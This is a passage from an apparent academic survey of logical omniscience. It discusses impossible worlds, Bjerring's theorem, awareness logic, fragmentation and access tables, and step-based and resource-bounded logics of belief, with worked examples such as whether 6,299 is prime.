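Now take any conditional φ → ψ. The truth table for → fixes whether φ → ψ or its negation belongs with the φ or ¬φ and the ψ or ¬ψ that w contains. If w has the wrong one, a contradiction follows in a single step:

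| w contains | It should contain | If it has the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | φ → ψ | ¬(φ → ψ) gives ¬ψ, against ψ |
| φ and ¬ψ | ¬(φ → ψ) | φ and φ → ψ give ψ, against ¬ψ |
| ¬φ and ψ | φ → ψ | ¬(φ → ψ) gives φ, against ¬φ |
| ¬φ and ¬ψ | φ → ψ | ¬(φ → ψ) gives φ, against ¬φ |

The second row is a failure of modus ponens. The other rows use a rule that lets an agent infer both φ and ¬ψ from ¬(φ → ψ) in one step. The rule is sound because φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.

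The remaining possibility is that w has the right sentence in every case. Then w is consistent. To see this, count a simple sentence as true if w contains it and false otherwise, and work out the truth values of compound sentences in the ordinary way. The true sentences are then exactly those in w:

- For simple sentences, this holds by definition.
- If it holds for φ, it holds for ¬φ, because w contains ¬φ exactly when it does not contain φ.
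- If it holds for φ and for ψ, it holds for φ → ψ, because w agrees with the truth table.

So all the sentences in w can be true together, and w is not an impossible world after all.

An inconsistent complete world must therefore contain a pair φ and ¬φ, a failed modus ponens or a failed negated conditional, all of which are blatant. So if there are impossible worlds and every world is complete, then some world is blatantly impossible.

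The number of steps depends on the rules. Without the special rule for negated conditionals, refuting some of these worlds would take a few steps instead of one. But the same small number would be enough to refute every complete impossible world, however hard the original inconsistency was to detect.

Bjerring's *Problems in Epistemic Space* gives another proof that makes the reason clearer. Suppose a complete world lacks some consequence of its own truths. Any proof of that consequence from those truths has a first line that is missing from the world. The earlier lines are all in the world, so the missing line follows from them in one step. Since the world is complete, it contains the negation of the missing line, so that same step produces a contradiction.

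Bjerring proves this for propositional logic, but the argument works for any system in which each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so it covers the example of the school with 6,299 students. A complete world that contains the axioms of arithmetic and "6,299 is not prime" lacks some line of the proof that 6,299 is prime. If the first missing line is "17 does not divide 6,299", the world contains "17 divides 6,299". But it also contains the earlier lines from which the opposite follows in one step, including the calculation that 17 times 370 is 6,290, which leaves a remainder of 9.

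This undermines the idea of grading impossible worlds by how much reasoning it takes to expose them, if the worlds are complete. One step exposes every complete impossible world, so an agent capable of a single step can access only possible worlds and is logically omniscient. The grading was supposed to rule out more impossible worlds for an agent that can take 256 steps than for one that can take fewer.

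### Incomplete worlds

The natural response is to give up completeness. The set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C} can then be a world as it stands. It contains neither B → C nor its negation, so it still takes two steps to derive a contradiction. The theorem also doesn't apply to the impossible world v in the earlier model of the school, because only four sentences are true there.

However, if worlds can be incomplete, a world can contain A ∧ B and nothing else, not even A, B, or an obvious truth such as A → A. A ban on blatant contradictions does not exclude this world, because no contradiction follows from A ∧ B. An agent who has access to it might believe "it is Monday and it is term time" without believing "it is Monday". The agent would not believe "if it is Monday, it is Monday" either.

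If we let a competent agent reject any world that omits something derivable from its contents in one step, the agent becomes logically omniscient again, as Bjerring shows. Suppose a world lacks one of its own logical consequences. In a proof of that consequence, the first line missing from the world follows in one step from what the world already contains, so the agent rejects the world. This leaves only worlds closed under logic. But if the agent cannot reject any world for omitting a consequence, nothing guarantees that it draws even the simplest inference.

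A compromise would be to require worlds to contain some trivial consequences and not others. For instance, every world that contains a conjunction might have to contain both halves. The agent would then make any number of inferences of the required kind, but might fail to make even one of any other kind. Like the weaker logics, this limits which rules an agent can use, not how much work it can do.

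Bjerring concludes that a model of limited reasoners must give up the principle that gaining information always means eliminating worlds. This seems right for information gained by inference. When an agent works out that B → C, it fills in something that the world containing our four sentences left open. It does not learn that this world was the wrong one, so a better model would replace the world with a fuller one.

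Some people also want incomplete worlds so that they can represent ignorance of whole subjects. Bjerring suggests that a smaller language could do this instead. If the language we use for William III has no sentences about nuclear war, his worlds can be complete in that language and still leave nuclear war out. But a smaller language does not avoid the theorem, because the proof uses only sentences and their parts. To block the proof in our example, we would have to remove B → C from the language and keep A → (B → C), although nobody could understand the longer sentence without understanding the shorter one.

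### Jago's proposal that access is indeterminate

Jago accepts that worlds can be incomplete and that agents have oversights, but argues that it is never determinate that an agent has a particular oversight. The idea comes from the sorites paradox about vague words. A party guest who takes 3 sweets from a box is not greedy and one who takes 1,000 is, but it never seems that one more sweet could make the difference. There must be a cut-off, but nobody is in a position to say where. Jago thinks long proofs are similar. If an agent knows the premises but not the conclusion, its knowledge must stop at some step, but nobody can rationally assert that it stops at any particular step.

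In the formal version, each world has a list of sentences true there and a list of sentences false there. A sentence may be on neither list. Jago ranks worlds by the size of the smallest proof that they are impossible, and gives consistent worlds an infinite rank. A world must have a high enough rank to count as a possibility for a rational agent, but how high is indeterminate.

For a fixed threshold, a conclusion follows trivially from some premises if no world above the threshold has the premises on its true list and the conclusion on its false list. The conclusion need not be on the true list, and this blocks the collapse argument. Even if φ follows trivially from an agent's beliefs, φ may be missing from the true list of some of the agent's accessible worlds, in which case the next step of the argument can't use φ as a premise.

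Access is indeterminate in the following way. For each sentence φ, there is a variant of the agent's set of accessible worlds:

- If φ is on the false list of no accessible world, the variant leaves out the impossible worlds where φ is not on the true list.
- Otherwise, the variant is the same as the original set.

A claim about the agent's knowledge is determinately true if it is true on the original set and on all the variants.

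Jago's main theorem is that if an agent determinately knows some premises and φ follows trivially from them, then it is not determinate that the agent fails to know φ. The premises are true at every accessible world, so none of those worlds has φ on its false list. The variant for φ therefore contains only worlds where φ is true, and the agent knows φ on that variant. Jago adds that one may rationally assert only what is determinate. So we can be sure that an agent has oversights, but we can never rationally assert that a particular trivial consequence is one of them.

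We can apply this to the earlier model of the school by treating belief as Jago treats knowledge. In that model, the agent believes s ("the school has 6,299 students") and s → q ("if so, the number of students is prime"), but not q. Neither q nor its negation is true at the impossible world v, so the variant for q leaves out v. Only the possible world w remains, and q is true there. It is therefore indeterminate whether the agent believes q, as the theorem implies.

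"6,299 is prime" is also true at w. On the variant for q, the agent believes that too, so it is not determinate that the agent lacks this belief. But the agent was supposed to be a clear case of someone who has not done the 22 divisions. A model with many more impossible worlds could avoid the problem, but Jago's definitions do not require one. The theorem rules out determinate failures to know trivial consequences, but it does not ensure that agents determinately fail to know difficult ones.

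Bjerring and Skipper agree that oversights must exist but do not think indeterminacy is the way to reconcile them with competence. They treat competence as an ability to move from one belief state to another. An agent can lack a belief in a trivial consequence and still be competent, because it can form the belief as soon as the question comes up. This also suggests a simpler reason why oversights are hard to catch. Asking about a trivial consequence usually makes the agent draw it, so the oversight disappears whether or not its boundaries are vague.

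The two explanations have different implications for neural networks. Suppose that a language model accepts s and s → q, then replies "I don't know" when asked about q. We would naturally say that it has missed a trivial consequence. On Jago's account, nobody could rationally assert this of an agent that determinately believes both premises. On the other account, the reply is ordinary evidence that the model lacked the belief that q and failed to infer it when prompted.

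### Restricting accessibility from outside

Bjerring's theorem is compatible with the permissive worlds of Rantala and Priest, some of which are blatantly impossible. Bjerring grants that some of these worlds would suit a competent but limited agent, and asks for a procedure for selecting them. Declaring every blatantly impossible world inaccessible would not help if the worlds are complete, because the theorem would then apply to the remaining accessible worlds. The restriction therefore has to be based on facts about the agent rather than on how obvious a world's impossibility is.

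With a restriction of that kind, even complete worlds would work. Suppose an agent has access to two complete worlds that both contain A, B, A → (B → C) and ¬C. One also contains B → C, and the other contains ¬(B → C). Each world is blatantly impossible, but the agent believes only what is true at both, so it believes those four sentences and neither B → C nor its negation. If the two worlds differ enough in other respects, no contradiction follows in one step from anything the agent believes, and its beliefs are subtly inconsistent, as we wanted.

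Bjerring's reasoning suggests the objection that neither world is a way things might be for this agent, since the agent could reject either in one step. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what accessible worlds are supposed to be. If each has to be a situation that the agent could take seriously, blatantly impossible worlds are unacceptable and the theorem applies. If the worlds together only have to represent the agent's beliefs, blatantly impossible ones are acceptable, but the worlds do not explain why the agent has drawn some consequences and not others. Bjerring and Skipper look for that explanation in the agent's steps of reasoning, and the philosopher Zeynep Soysal in what the agent's algorithm can compute.

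## Limits of attention: awareness sets and divided belief states

Bjerring's theorem matters only to theories that use impossible worlds. Two other approaches keep every world logically possible and attribute the agent's limits to its attention or memory. Awareness logic excludes from the agent's beliefs any consequence that the agent is not in a position to consider. Fragmentation divides an agent's beliefs among several states, and the situation determines which state guides the agent's actions.

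### Belief that requires awareness

Standard epistemic logic assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that the agent has every simple sentence in view from the start. In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern dropped this assumption. Their models add an awareness set A(w), which contains the sentences that the agent can consider at world w. Halpern and Pucella give the resulting clause for knowledge, and for belief it becomes:

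The agent explicitly believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w and φ is in A(w).

Implicit belief keeps the standard clause, without the awareness set, so it is still closed under logic.

Suppose the agent in the school example has read the annual report but never thought about primes. Its awareness set contains "the school has 6,299 students" but not "the number of students is prime". Both sentences are true at every accessible world. The agent therefore believes explicitly that there are 6,299 students, but only implicitly that their number is prime.

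Any set of sentences can be an awareness set, so an agent that is aware of "6,299 students and 400 teachers" but not of "400 teachers" can believe the first without believing the second. For any finite set of beliefs, some awareness model fits it. Halpern and Pucella prove this with an agent that has no accessible worlds. Such an agent implicitly believes everything, so it explicitly believes exactly the sentences in its awareness set, and the model is only a list of its beliefs.

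But if at least one world must be accessible, all the agent's explicit beliefs must be true together at some possible world. The agent can still overlook any consequence of its beliefs, but the beliefs cannot contradict one another, even in hidden ways. This rules out the subtly inconsistent set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C} from the discussion of Bjerring's theorem and, if arithmetic holds at every possible world, the agent who hastily takes 6,299 to be a multiple of 7. So awareness sets can explain why someone fails to draw a conclusion, but they are much less useful for explaining mistakes.

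### Awareness as vocabulary

Most applications of awareness logic restrict the awareness set so that the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every simple sentence in it. The agent's awareness then amounts to a vocabulary.

This fits the case of William III, whose vocabulary did not include "England can avoid a nuclear war", so he has no explicit belief that England either can or cannot avoid one. Closure under disjunction also fails where it should, because an agent without the concept of a neutrino does not believe "the school has 6,299 students or neutrinos have mass". Anyone who believes "6,299 students and 400 teachers" now believes each half, since being aware of a conjunction requires being aware of its parts.

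However, the agent is still logically omniscient within its vocabulary. Suppose an agent explicitly believes φ, φ entails ψ, and the agent's vocabulary covers ψ. Then ψ is true at every accessible world because φ is, and the agent is aware of ψ, so it explicitly believes ψ. By the same reasoning, it believes every logical truth it can express in its vocabulary. Twenty simple sentences allow more than a million combinations of truth and falsity, yet an agent with that vocabulary never overlooks a logical relation among the sentences built from them.

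### Understanding a question without knowing the answer

Now someone asks the agent whether 6,299 is prime. The agent understands the question, thinks for a moment and says "I don't know". It is aware of the sentence "6,299 is prime", which is true at every accessible world. By the awareness clause, being asked the question is therefore enough to make the agent explicitly believe that 6,299 is prime.

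In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) mention the similar case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate. They treat this as a limit on resources and say they do not intend their notion of awareness to capture it.

One could instead make awareness more demanding. Kubono and Tojo distinguish "awareness of" a sentence, the ability to refer to or entertain it, from "awareness that". Some authors, including Fagin and Halpern, extend "awareness that" to cover whether the agent can compute a sentence's truth in a limited time. On that reading, "6,299 is prime" stays out of the awareness set until the agent can work it out in the time allowed. This gives the right result, but the computation now provides the explanation, and the awareness set only records its output.

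The objection is particularly serious for language models. When a user asks a model whether 6,299 is prime, the whole question is in the model's input, so a lack of awareness in the ordinary sense probably doesn't explain a wrong answer.

### What recent awareness logics change

Kubono and Tojo do correct another fault in Fagin and Halpern's original definition, which can count someone as explicitly knowing an answer they cannot work out. For example, a student in an exam has to say whether a certain angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. The student has learned the geometry needed, including the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, but does not have this theorem in mind during the exam. The student therefore never considers an intermediate result, that two of the angles add up to 60 degrees, and cannot answer the question. On Fagin and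 Halpern's definition, the student still explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, because this follows from what the student implicitly knows and the question itself makes the student aware of that possibility.

In the new logic, two worlds look the same to an agent if they differ only in sentences the agent is unaware of. To know φ explicitly, the agent must be aware of φ, and φ must be true at every world reachable from the actual world by a chain of steps. Each step goes to a world that looks the same to the agent or to one the agent's information leaves open.

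Three worlds are enough for the example. At the actual world w, the two angles add up to 60 degrees and the angle in question is 30 degrees. World v is the same except that the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees. At world u, the angle in question is not 30 degrees. The forgetful student cannot tell w from v, and an agent at v could not rule out u. This chain from w to v to u leads to a world where the answer is false, so the student does not explicitly know it. The other student is aware of the intermediate result and can tell w from v, so the chain does not connect w to u for that student.

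This is an improvement, because a conclusion no longer counts as explicit knowledge when the agent is unaware of a step it depends on. But Kubono and Tojo also show that explicit knowledge is still closed under logical consequence within the agent's vocabulary, and that an agent aware of every simple sentence is logically omniscient again.

Suppose the agent in the school example implicitly knows 22 simple sentences: "2 does not divide 6,299", "3 does not divide 6,299" and so on up to 79. An agent that has never thought about 17 is like the forgetful student, and may fail to know that 6,299 is prime. Now suppose someone hands this agent a sheet listing all 22 questions. If these are the only sentences it was unaware of, it now knows explicitly that 6,299 is prime, without doing any division.

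Kubyshkina and Petrolo use topics instead of vocabularies and define ignorance directly. An agent is ignorant whether φ if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or if φ is true at some accessible worlds and false at others. The topic of a compound sentence combines the topics of its parts, so grasping topics works much like having a vocabulary. The definition correctly classifies William III as ignorant about nuclear war, because he does not grasp the topic. But an agent who understands prime numbers and doesn't know whether 6,299 is prime does not count as ignorant, because "6,299 is prime" is true at every accessible world.

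Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, study awareness of other agents, such as a self-driving car's awareness that one of the vehicles behind it is a police car. Their logic is not about omniscience, and its axioms keep knowledge closed under known implication.

### Divided belief states

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel (Bjerring and Tang 2023, *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*). These beliefs could not all be true, so on the standard semantics he believed everything. Lewis suggested in 1982 that such beliefs belong to separate, internally consistent fragments that guide a person in different situations.

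Stalnaker developed the idea in a 1984 book. On his account, a person can be in several belief states at once. Each state is a set of possible worlds, so the beliefs within it are consistent and closed under logic. The person believes whatever is true in every world of at least one state. But if "it is raining" belongs to one state and "if it is raining, the match is off" belongs to another, the person may never conclude that the match is off.

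Stalnaker took mathematical ignorance to be ignorance about words, and he needed fragmentation to defend this view. The view does not explain the earlier school example, because closure also applies to what the agent knows about words. Stalnaker raised the same problem about someone who knows that a logical system's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. Closure implies that this person knows that every theorem is true. Fragmentation avoids this result if the relevant facts are spread over several belief states.

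### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare memory to a phone book. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader quickly find who has a given number. Predicting what someone will do therefore requires knowing both what information the person has and when the person can use it.

Elga and Rayo record this in an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition (a type of situation where the agent has to act or answer) with the information available to the agent in that situation. Their example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. The last column below adds what Jack does in each situation.

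| Elicitation condition | Information available | What Jack does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone mentions Beatrice Ogden and asks where she lives | Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H | Answers immediately |
| Someone asks who lives in apartment 23-H | Nothing relevant | Groans, says he knows this, and cannot answer |

Jack should be able to answer both questions if he simply believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if he does not. We can predict what he actually does from the table if we assume that he tries to get what he wants using the information in the row that applies.

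A table can also represent conflicting beliefs. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. Suppose a second witness picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones. We could say that each witness believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he did not, but an access table distinguishes them by specifying which belief guides which action.

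A table with a separate row for every possible question would only list the agent's behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo want rows that are fine enough to capture most of the agent's rational behaviour but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They give no rule for deciding how finely to divide the conditions, so two researchers could reasonably draw up different tables for the same agent.

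The rows of an access table need not correspond to parts of the agent's mind, and the agent can produce the information when needed instead of storing it in advance. Access tables therefore suit neural networks, with prompts as the obvious elicitation conditions. Information that a probe finds in a network's activations belongs in a row only if the network can use it under that row's condition.

### What an agent with an access table believes

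Stalnaker's rule, that a person believes whatever at least one state includes, works poorly for access tables. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, explain why with a crossword clue for a word ending in MT. The solver knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but cannot think of it. Each row of the table now contains credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The solver's credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in the row for having just heard the word mentioned, but low in the row for working on the puzzle unprompted.

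If a high credence in one row were enough for confidence, the solver would be confident both that "dreamt" is such a word and that it is not. If confidence required a high credence in every row, the solver would not be confident that "dreamt" is a word, which also seems wrong. Elga and Rayo therefore ascribe a belief when the whole table predicts behaviour similar enough to what one would expect from someone with that belief. They call this a heuristic, and it gives no definite answer in a case like the witness's.

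### Spreading logical competence over the rows

The 2021 paper also aims to explain how an agent can be competent in logic without being omniscient. In its example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but he has left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so on this theory Watson is already certain of the answer and has no reason to look.

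Allowing Watson to have incoherent credences would not be enough, because a competent agent should still respect obvious entailments. For example, his credence in "it is sunny and windy" should not exceed his credence in "it is sunny". But the collapse argument then applies to credences too. If credence never falls from one sentence to the next in a chain of obvious entailments, his credence in the last sentence must be at least as high as in the first, however long the chain.

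Elga and Rayo's solution gives each row its own coherent credences and spreads Watson's logical competence over the rows. A row can be coherent and still leave logical questions open because its credences apply to possible worlds, and in some possible worlds people use words such as "and" differently. In each row, a competent agent rules out these deviant uses only for the sentences it is attending to. Jago objected to Cresswell's deviant worlds that first-year students could rule them all out. On Elga and Rayo's account, students rule out deviant uses for a few sentences at a time, and no row has to rule them out for every sentence.

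Watson can then learn logic by directing his attention. Let S be "it is sunny" and W "it is windy". One of Moriarty's associates offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true:

((S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S) ∧ (¬(W ∧ S) ∧ ((S ∧ W) ∨ W))

The sentence is a contradiction, since the left half is true only if it is sunny and the right half only if it is windy and not sunny. At first, Watson thinks it might be true. He then attends to S and ¬W and sees how S ∧ ¬W depends on them. Next he sees that (S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S is true exactly when S is. Each result becomes available in every row of his table. Eventually the whole sentence has probability 0 in every row, and he declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat what to think about next as a choice like any other, which Watson should make by weighing the expected benefits.

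Even this limited competence is demanding. Suppose a poker player is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck and is thinking about "it's an ace" and "it's a heart". The player has credence 4/52 in the first, 13/52 in the second, and 1/52 that both are true. The model requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "it's an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci, concede that by everyday standards a rational person could get this wrong.

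### Is each fragment still omniscient?

Bjerring and Tang object that fragmentation still leaves logical omniscience within each fragment. They take knowing a rule to mean having a piece of information. Knowing modus ponens, for example, means having the information that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true as well. If a fragment contains some premises and all the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them, it also contains the conclusion, however long the derivation, because it is closed under logic. With only two premises and rules for "not" and "if", a fragment already contains theorems too complicated for any ordinary person to work out.

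One reply is that the premises and the rules are never all in one fragment. Bjerring and Tang find it implausible that anyone's mind is so divided. Elga and Rayo can answer that their rows do not represent parts of a mind. But Bjerring and Tang also argue that if fragments can be arbitrarily small, nothing guarantees that the agent draws even the simplest inference, and this objection is harder to answer.

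Another reply is that someone can know a rule in general without recognising every instance of it, as often happens with students of logic. However, Bjerring and Tang assume that the agent understands the premises, so it has almost certainly noticed their logical form.

Elga and Rayo could also appeal to attention. A row only has to respect entailments among sentences that the agent is attending to, and the next conclusion in a derivation might not be one of those sentences. Bjerring and Tang reply with the example of an agent who has just inferred "S₁ and S₂" from S₁ and S₂. The next conclusion is "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)". The agent is already attending to both of its parts, and it is unclear why the agent would fail to attend to a slightly longer sentence that combines them.

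The objection shows that if a row contained a general rule, an agent who could recognise the rule's instances would be omniscient about whatever follows by that rule. Yet first-year students know modus ponens as a general rule and are not omniscient. The objection does not show that Elga and Rayo's formal model makes agents omniscient, because the model requires a row to cover only the finitely many sentences the agent is attending to, and no row has to contain a general rule.

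Perhaps this knowledge is better understood as an ability to move from premises to a conclusion. Bjerring and Tang consider a version of this view in which premises from two fragments produce a conclusion in a third. They object that it requires an account of how fragments interact, and that students could have the general information as well as this ability. The first objection seems right. Such an account would have to explain how much reasoning an agent can do, which the division into fragments does not explain.

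Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary cases. He finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude, because people can typically put together two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight. An agent with all eight facts in one fragment believes every consequence of them, while an agent with each fact in its own fragment cannot combine any. An access table could have a row for each pair and triple, but that would take 84 rows, and they would list the combinations the agent can manage without explaining why it fails with larger ones.

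## Belief as the product of reasoning steps

The number of facts an agent can put together depends partly on how long it has been reasoning. Models that use awareness sets or divided belief states leave this out, because the agent starts out believing every consequence the model allows it to believe. Other models treat reasoning as a process in which the agent acquires a belief only by taking the steps that lead to it.

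### Konolige's deduction model

An early version came from research on robots. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, describes an agent by an initial set of sentences in an internal language and a fixed set of inference rules. The agent believes the initial sentences and every sentence it can derive from them by applying the rules repeatedly. The rules may be incomplete, so the agent may not believe every logical consequence of its initial sentences.

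In the subtly inconsistent set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C}, A is "it is Monday", B is "it is term time" and C is "the school is open". An agent that starts with these sentences and has modus ponens as its only rule also believes B → C and C. It does not believe A ∧ B, because it has no rule for forming conjunctions. It believes both C and ¬C but does not believe everything, because modus ponens cannot derive an arbitrary sentence from that pair.

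Like the weaker logics, an incomplete set of rules restricts the kinds of inference an agent can make but not their number.

### Step logic

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, object that Konolige's model ignores the effort of deduction. They compare such models to a tray that conclusions drop into one at a time, with logicians studying only the final contents. Their step logic instead records what the agent believes at each moment.

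The agent has no beliefs at step 0. At every later step it may make observations, and it draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs at the previous step by one application of its rules. A separate rule of inheritance determines which old beliefs the agent keeps.

Suppose the agent observes our four sentences at step 1 and can use modus ponens. It carries each belief forward to the next step unless it also believes the negation, in which case it drops both.

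| Step | What the agent believes | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C | Observation |
| 2 | A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C, B → C | Modus ponens on A and A → (B → C) |
| 3 | A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C, B → C, C | Modus ponens on B and B → C |
| 4 | A, B, A → (B → C), B → C, C | It inherits neither C nor ¬C, but derives C again |

The beliefs are inconsistent from step 1, but the agent has no explicit contradiction to notice until step 3. It responds poorly at step 4. It saw that the school was closed but now believes that it is open, because it still has the premises for C and nothing restores ¬C. If the day is a public holiday, the agent should have given up A → (B → C). Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis argue that the same process should handle both contradictions and ordinary reasoning, since resolving a contradiction takes general knowledge of the subject. Here, the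 agent would need to know about holidays.

Step logic also lets the agent reason about time. A belief about what time it is now must not carry over to the next step, and the agent's beliefs about its own ignorance must be about an earlier step. If it tried to record at step 5 everything it doesn't believe at step 5, it would need infinitely many new beliefs, and adding them would change the set it was describing. It can only note that it did not believe a certain sentence at step 4. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use this device for a problem from the AI researcher Robert Moore, in which someone reasons that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* covers a puzzle in which each wise man works out the colour of a spot on his own forehead. He relies partly on how long the others have stayed silent, which is evidence only if reasoning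 takes time.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis show that, for the simplest step logic, a theory describing the agent from outside determines which sentences the agent believes at each step. The agent also eventually comes to believe every truth of propositional logic.

The requirement to draw every available conclusion is less realistic. Suppose the agent starts with the same four sentences, but its only rule joins any two beliefs, in either order, into a conjunction, and can also join a belief to itself. The agent has 4 beliefs at step 1, 20 at step 2, 404 at step 3 and 163,220 at step 4. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis want each step to add only a few beliefs. They planned to restrict the agent to relevant ones, but a test of relevance would be a further theory of how the agent reasons.

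### What an agent can come to believe

Bjerring and Skipper combine reasoning steps with impossible worlds. They keep the usual clause for belief and add an operator ⟨n⟩. The sentence ⟨n⟩Bφ means that the agent believes φ after some sequence of n reasoning steps, each applying one rule from a set R. The guiding idea of an earlier paper, which Skipper published under the name Rasmussen, is that a limited agent's knowledge obeys no closure principle except the trivial one from φ to φ, but that we can still expect the agent to make some inferences.

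Bjerring and Skipper define ⟨n⟩ by adding sentences to impossible worlds. An n-expansion of an impossible world is another impossible world that keeps all the first world's truths and adds only sentences derivable from them within n steps. A possible world already contains all the consequences of its truths, so its only expansion is itself. Reasoning replaces each world accessible to the agent with one of that world's n-expansions. ⟨n⟩Bφ is true if the n-expansions can be chosen so that φ is true at all of them.

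For example, in the earlier model of the school with 6,299 students, the agent has access to a possible world w and an impossible world v. The only truths in v are s ("the school has 6,299 students"), s → q ("if the school has 6,299 students, the number of students is prime"), s ∧ t ("the school has 6,299 students and 400 teachers") and ¬m ("6,299 is not prime").

The agent does not believe q, because q is not true at v. But q follows at v by one use of modus ponens, and it is already true at w, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true. Similarly, the agent does not believe t but can come to believe it in one step if R has a rule for inferring each conjunct from a conjunction. This makes it much less odd for an agent to believe "6,299 students and 400 teachers" without believing "400 teachers".

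The agent cannot come to believe m in this model, however many steps it takes, because m does not follow from the four sentences at v. If v also contained the axioms of arithmetic, a long enough proof would add m to it. The expanded world would then contain both m and ¬m, but the agent would believe only m, since ¬m is not true at w.

The operator blocks the collapse argument because it counts reasoning steps. Suppose an agent believes p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and p₃ → p₄. The argument needs the agent to believe p₂ already, so that modus ponens can apply again, but Bjerring and Skipper's model gives only ⟨1⟩Bp₂, then ⟨2⟩Bp₃ and ⟨3⟩Bp₄. Their main theorem generalises this result. If a conclusion follows from some premises in n steps, and the agent can come to believe each premise after a certain number of steps, then it can come to believe the conclusion after n plus the sum of those numbers.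 For example, if it can come to believe p after one step and p → q after two, it can come to believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, where the final 1 is the modus ponens step.

Now suppose that these four sentences are all the agent believes, and that it can apply modus ponens only once. The one trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it does not yet believe. Bjerring and Skipper use an agent like this to argue against Jago's view that it is never determinate which trivial consequence an agent has missed, since we know exactly what this agent has missed.

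Bjerring and Skipper add that ⟨n⟩B is false of any consequence that takes more than n steps to derive from what the agent believes. This holds only if the steps are counted from everything already true at the accessible worlds, not just from some chosen premises. For example, an agent that also remembers p₃ can reach p₄ in one step, although the proof from p₁ still takes three.

The model still places no restriction on an agent's initial beliefs, because it allows an impossible world for any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences. If we fix R and the number of steps in advance, it does restrict how those beliefs can change. For example, a model whose rules include modus ponens does not fit an agent that accepts s and s → q but cannot reach q in one step. The model is therefore more informative than open worlds alone, which fit any set of beliefs.

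### Rules with different costs

Counting steps treats every rule as equally hard. In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019) instead give each agent a limited capacity and specify how much of it each rule uses. They cite experiments in which people find modus tollens, the rule that derives ¬φ from φ → ψ and ¬ψ, harder than modus ponens.

In one example, an agent knows ¬¬φ and φ → ψ, and has 5 units of time and 10 of memory. Removing a double negation takes 3 units of time and 1 of memory. Modus ponens and forming a conjunction each take 2 units of time and 2 of memory.

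| Inference | Time left | Memory left | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 10 | |
| Remove the double negation | 2 | 9 | φ |
| Modus ponens | 0 | 7 | ψ |
| Form a conjunction | Not enough time | 7 | None |

The agent therefore knows φ and knows ψ but cannot infer φ ∧ ψ, although the inference is trivial and the agent has memory left. The order of the steps also matters. If the agent had first joined its two premises into a conjunction, it would have had 3 units of time left. Removing the double negation would have used them up, and the agent would never have reached ψ.

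These demands on the agent's resources apply to what psychologists call slow thinking, which is deliberate and proceeds in steps. Solaki and colleagues also model fast thinking, in which an agent accepts new information without effort or checking. They rank worlds by how plausible the agent finds them, and the agent believes whatever is true at the most plausible ones. Fast thinking moves the worlds where the new information is true to the top of the ranking, and it uses none of the agent's resources.

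This explains how the wording of a fact can affect belief. Jill believes that 90% of patients survive the first month after an operation, and that if 90% survive, 10% die, but she hasn't concluded that 10% die. She also believes that the operation is safe. She has 15 units of time and 9 of memory, and applying modus ponens uses 3 units of time and 2 of memory. If she applies it to her two beliefs about survival and death, she comes to believe that 10% die. If she uses it to confirm that the operation is safe, she learns nothing new. Either way, she has 12 units of time and 7 of memory left.

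Reasoning can also remove worlds in this model. Solaki and colleagues do not allow any impossible world to contain both a sentence and its negation. A world that contains only A, A → C and ¬C is acceptable until the agent applies modus ponens. That step would put C alongside ¬C, so the world has no permissible expansion and drops out. Bjerring and Skipper would keep the world and add C to it.

Solaki and colleagues intend their logic both to describe how agents reason and to set a standard for how they ought to. Other things being equal, an agent should draw consequences until it runs out of resources. Solaki and colleagues note that it would be wrong to demand logical deductions from someone crossing a busy street. This standard is more reasonable than logical omniscience because the agent can meet it. The numbers in their examples are only illustrations. They leave it to experiments to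 determine how much of an agent's resources each reasoning step uses, and suggest that measurements of people's pupils and eye movements might help.

### Memory and messages

Jago, Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and others have developed related logics for programs that store facts and apply rules to them. In Jago's 2009 version, as Solaki and colleagues describe it, the agent moves to a new belief state each time it applies a rule. Work by Alechina and Logan adds limits on memory and the number of messages agents exchange.

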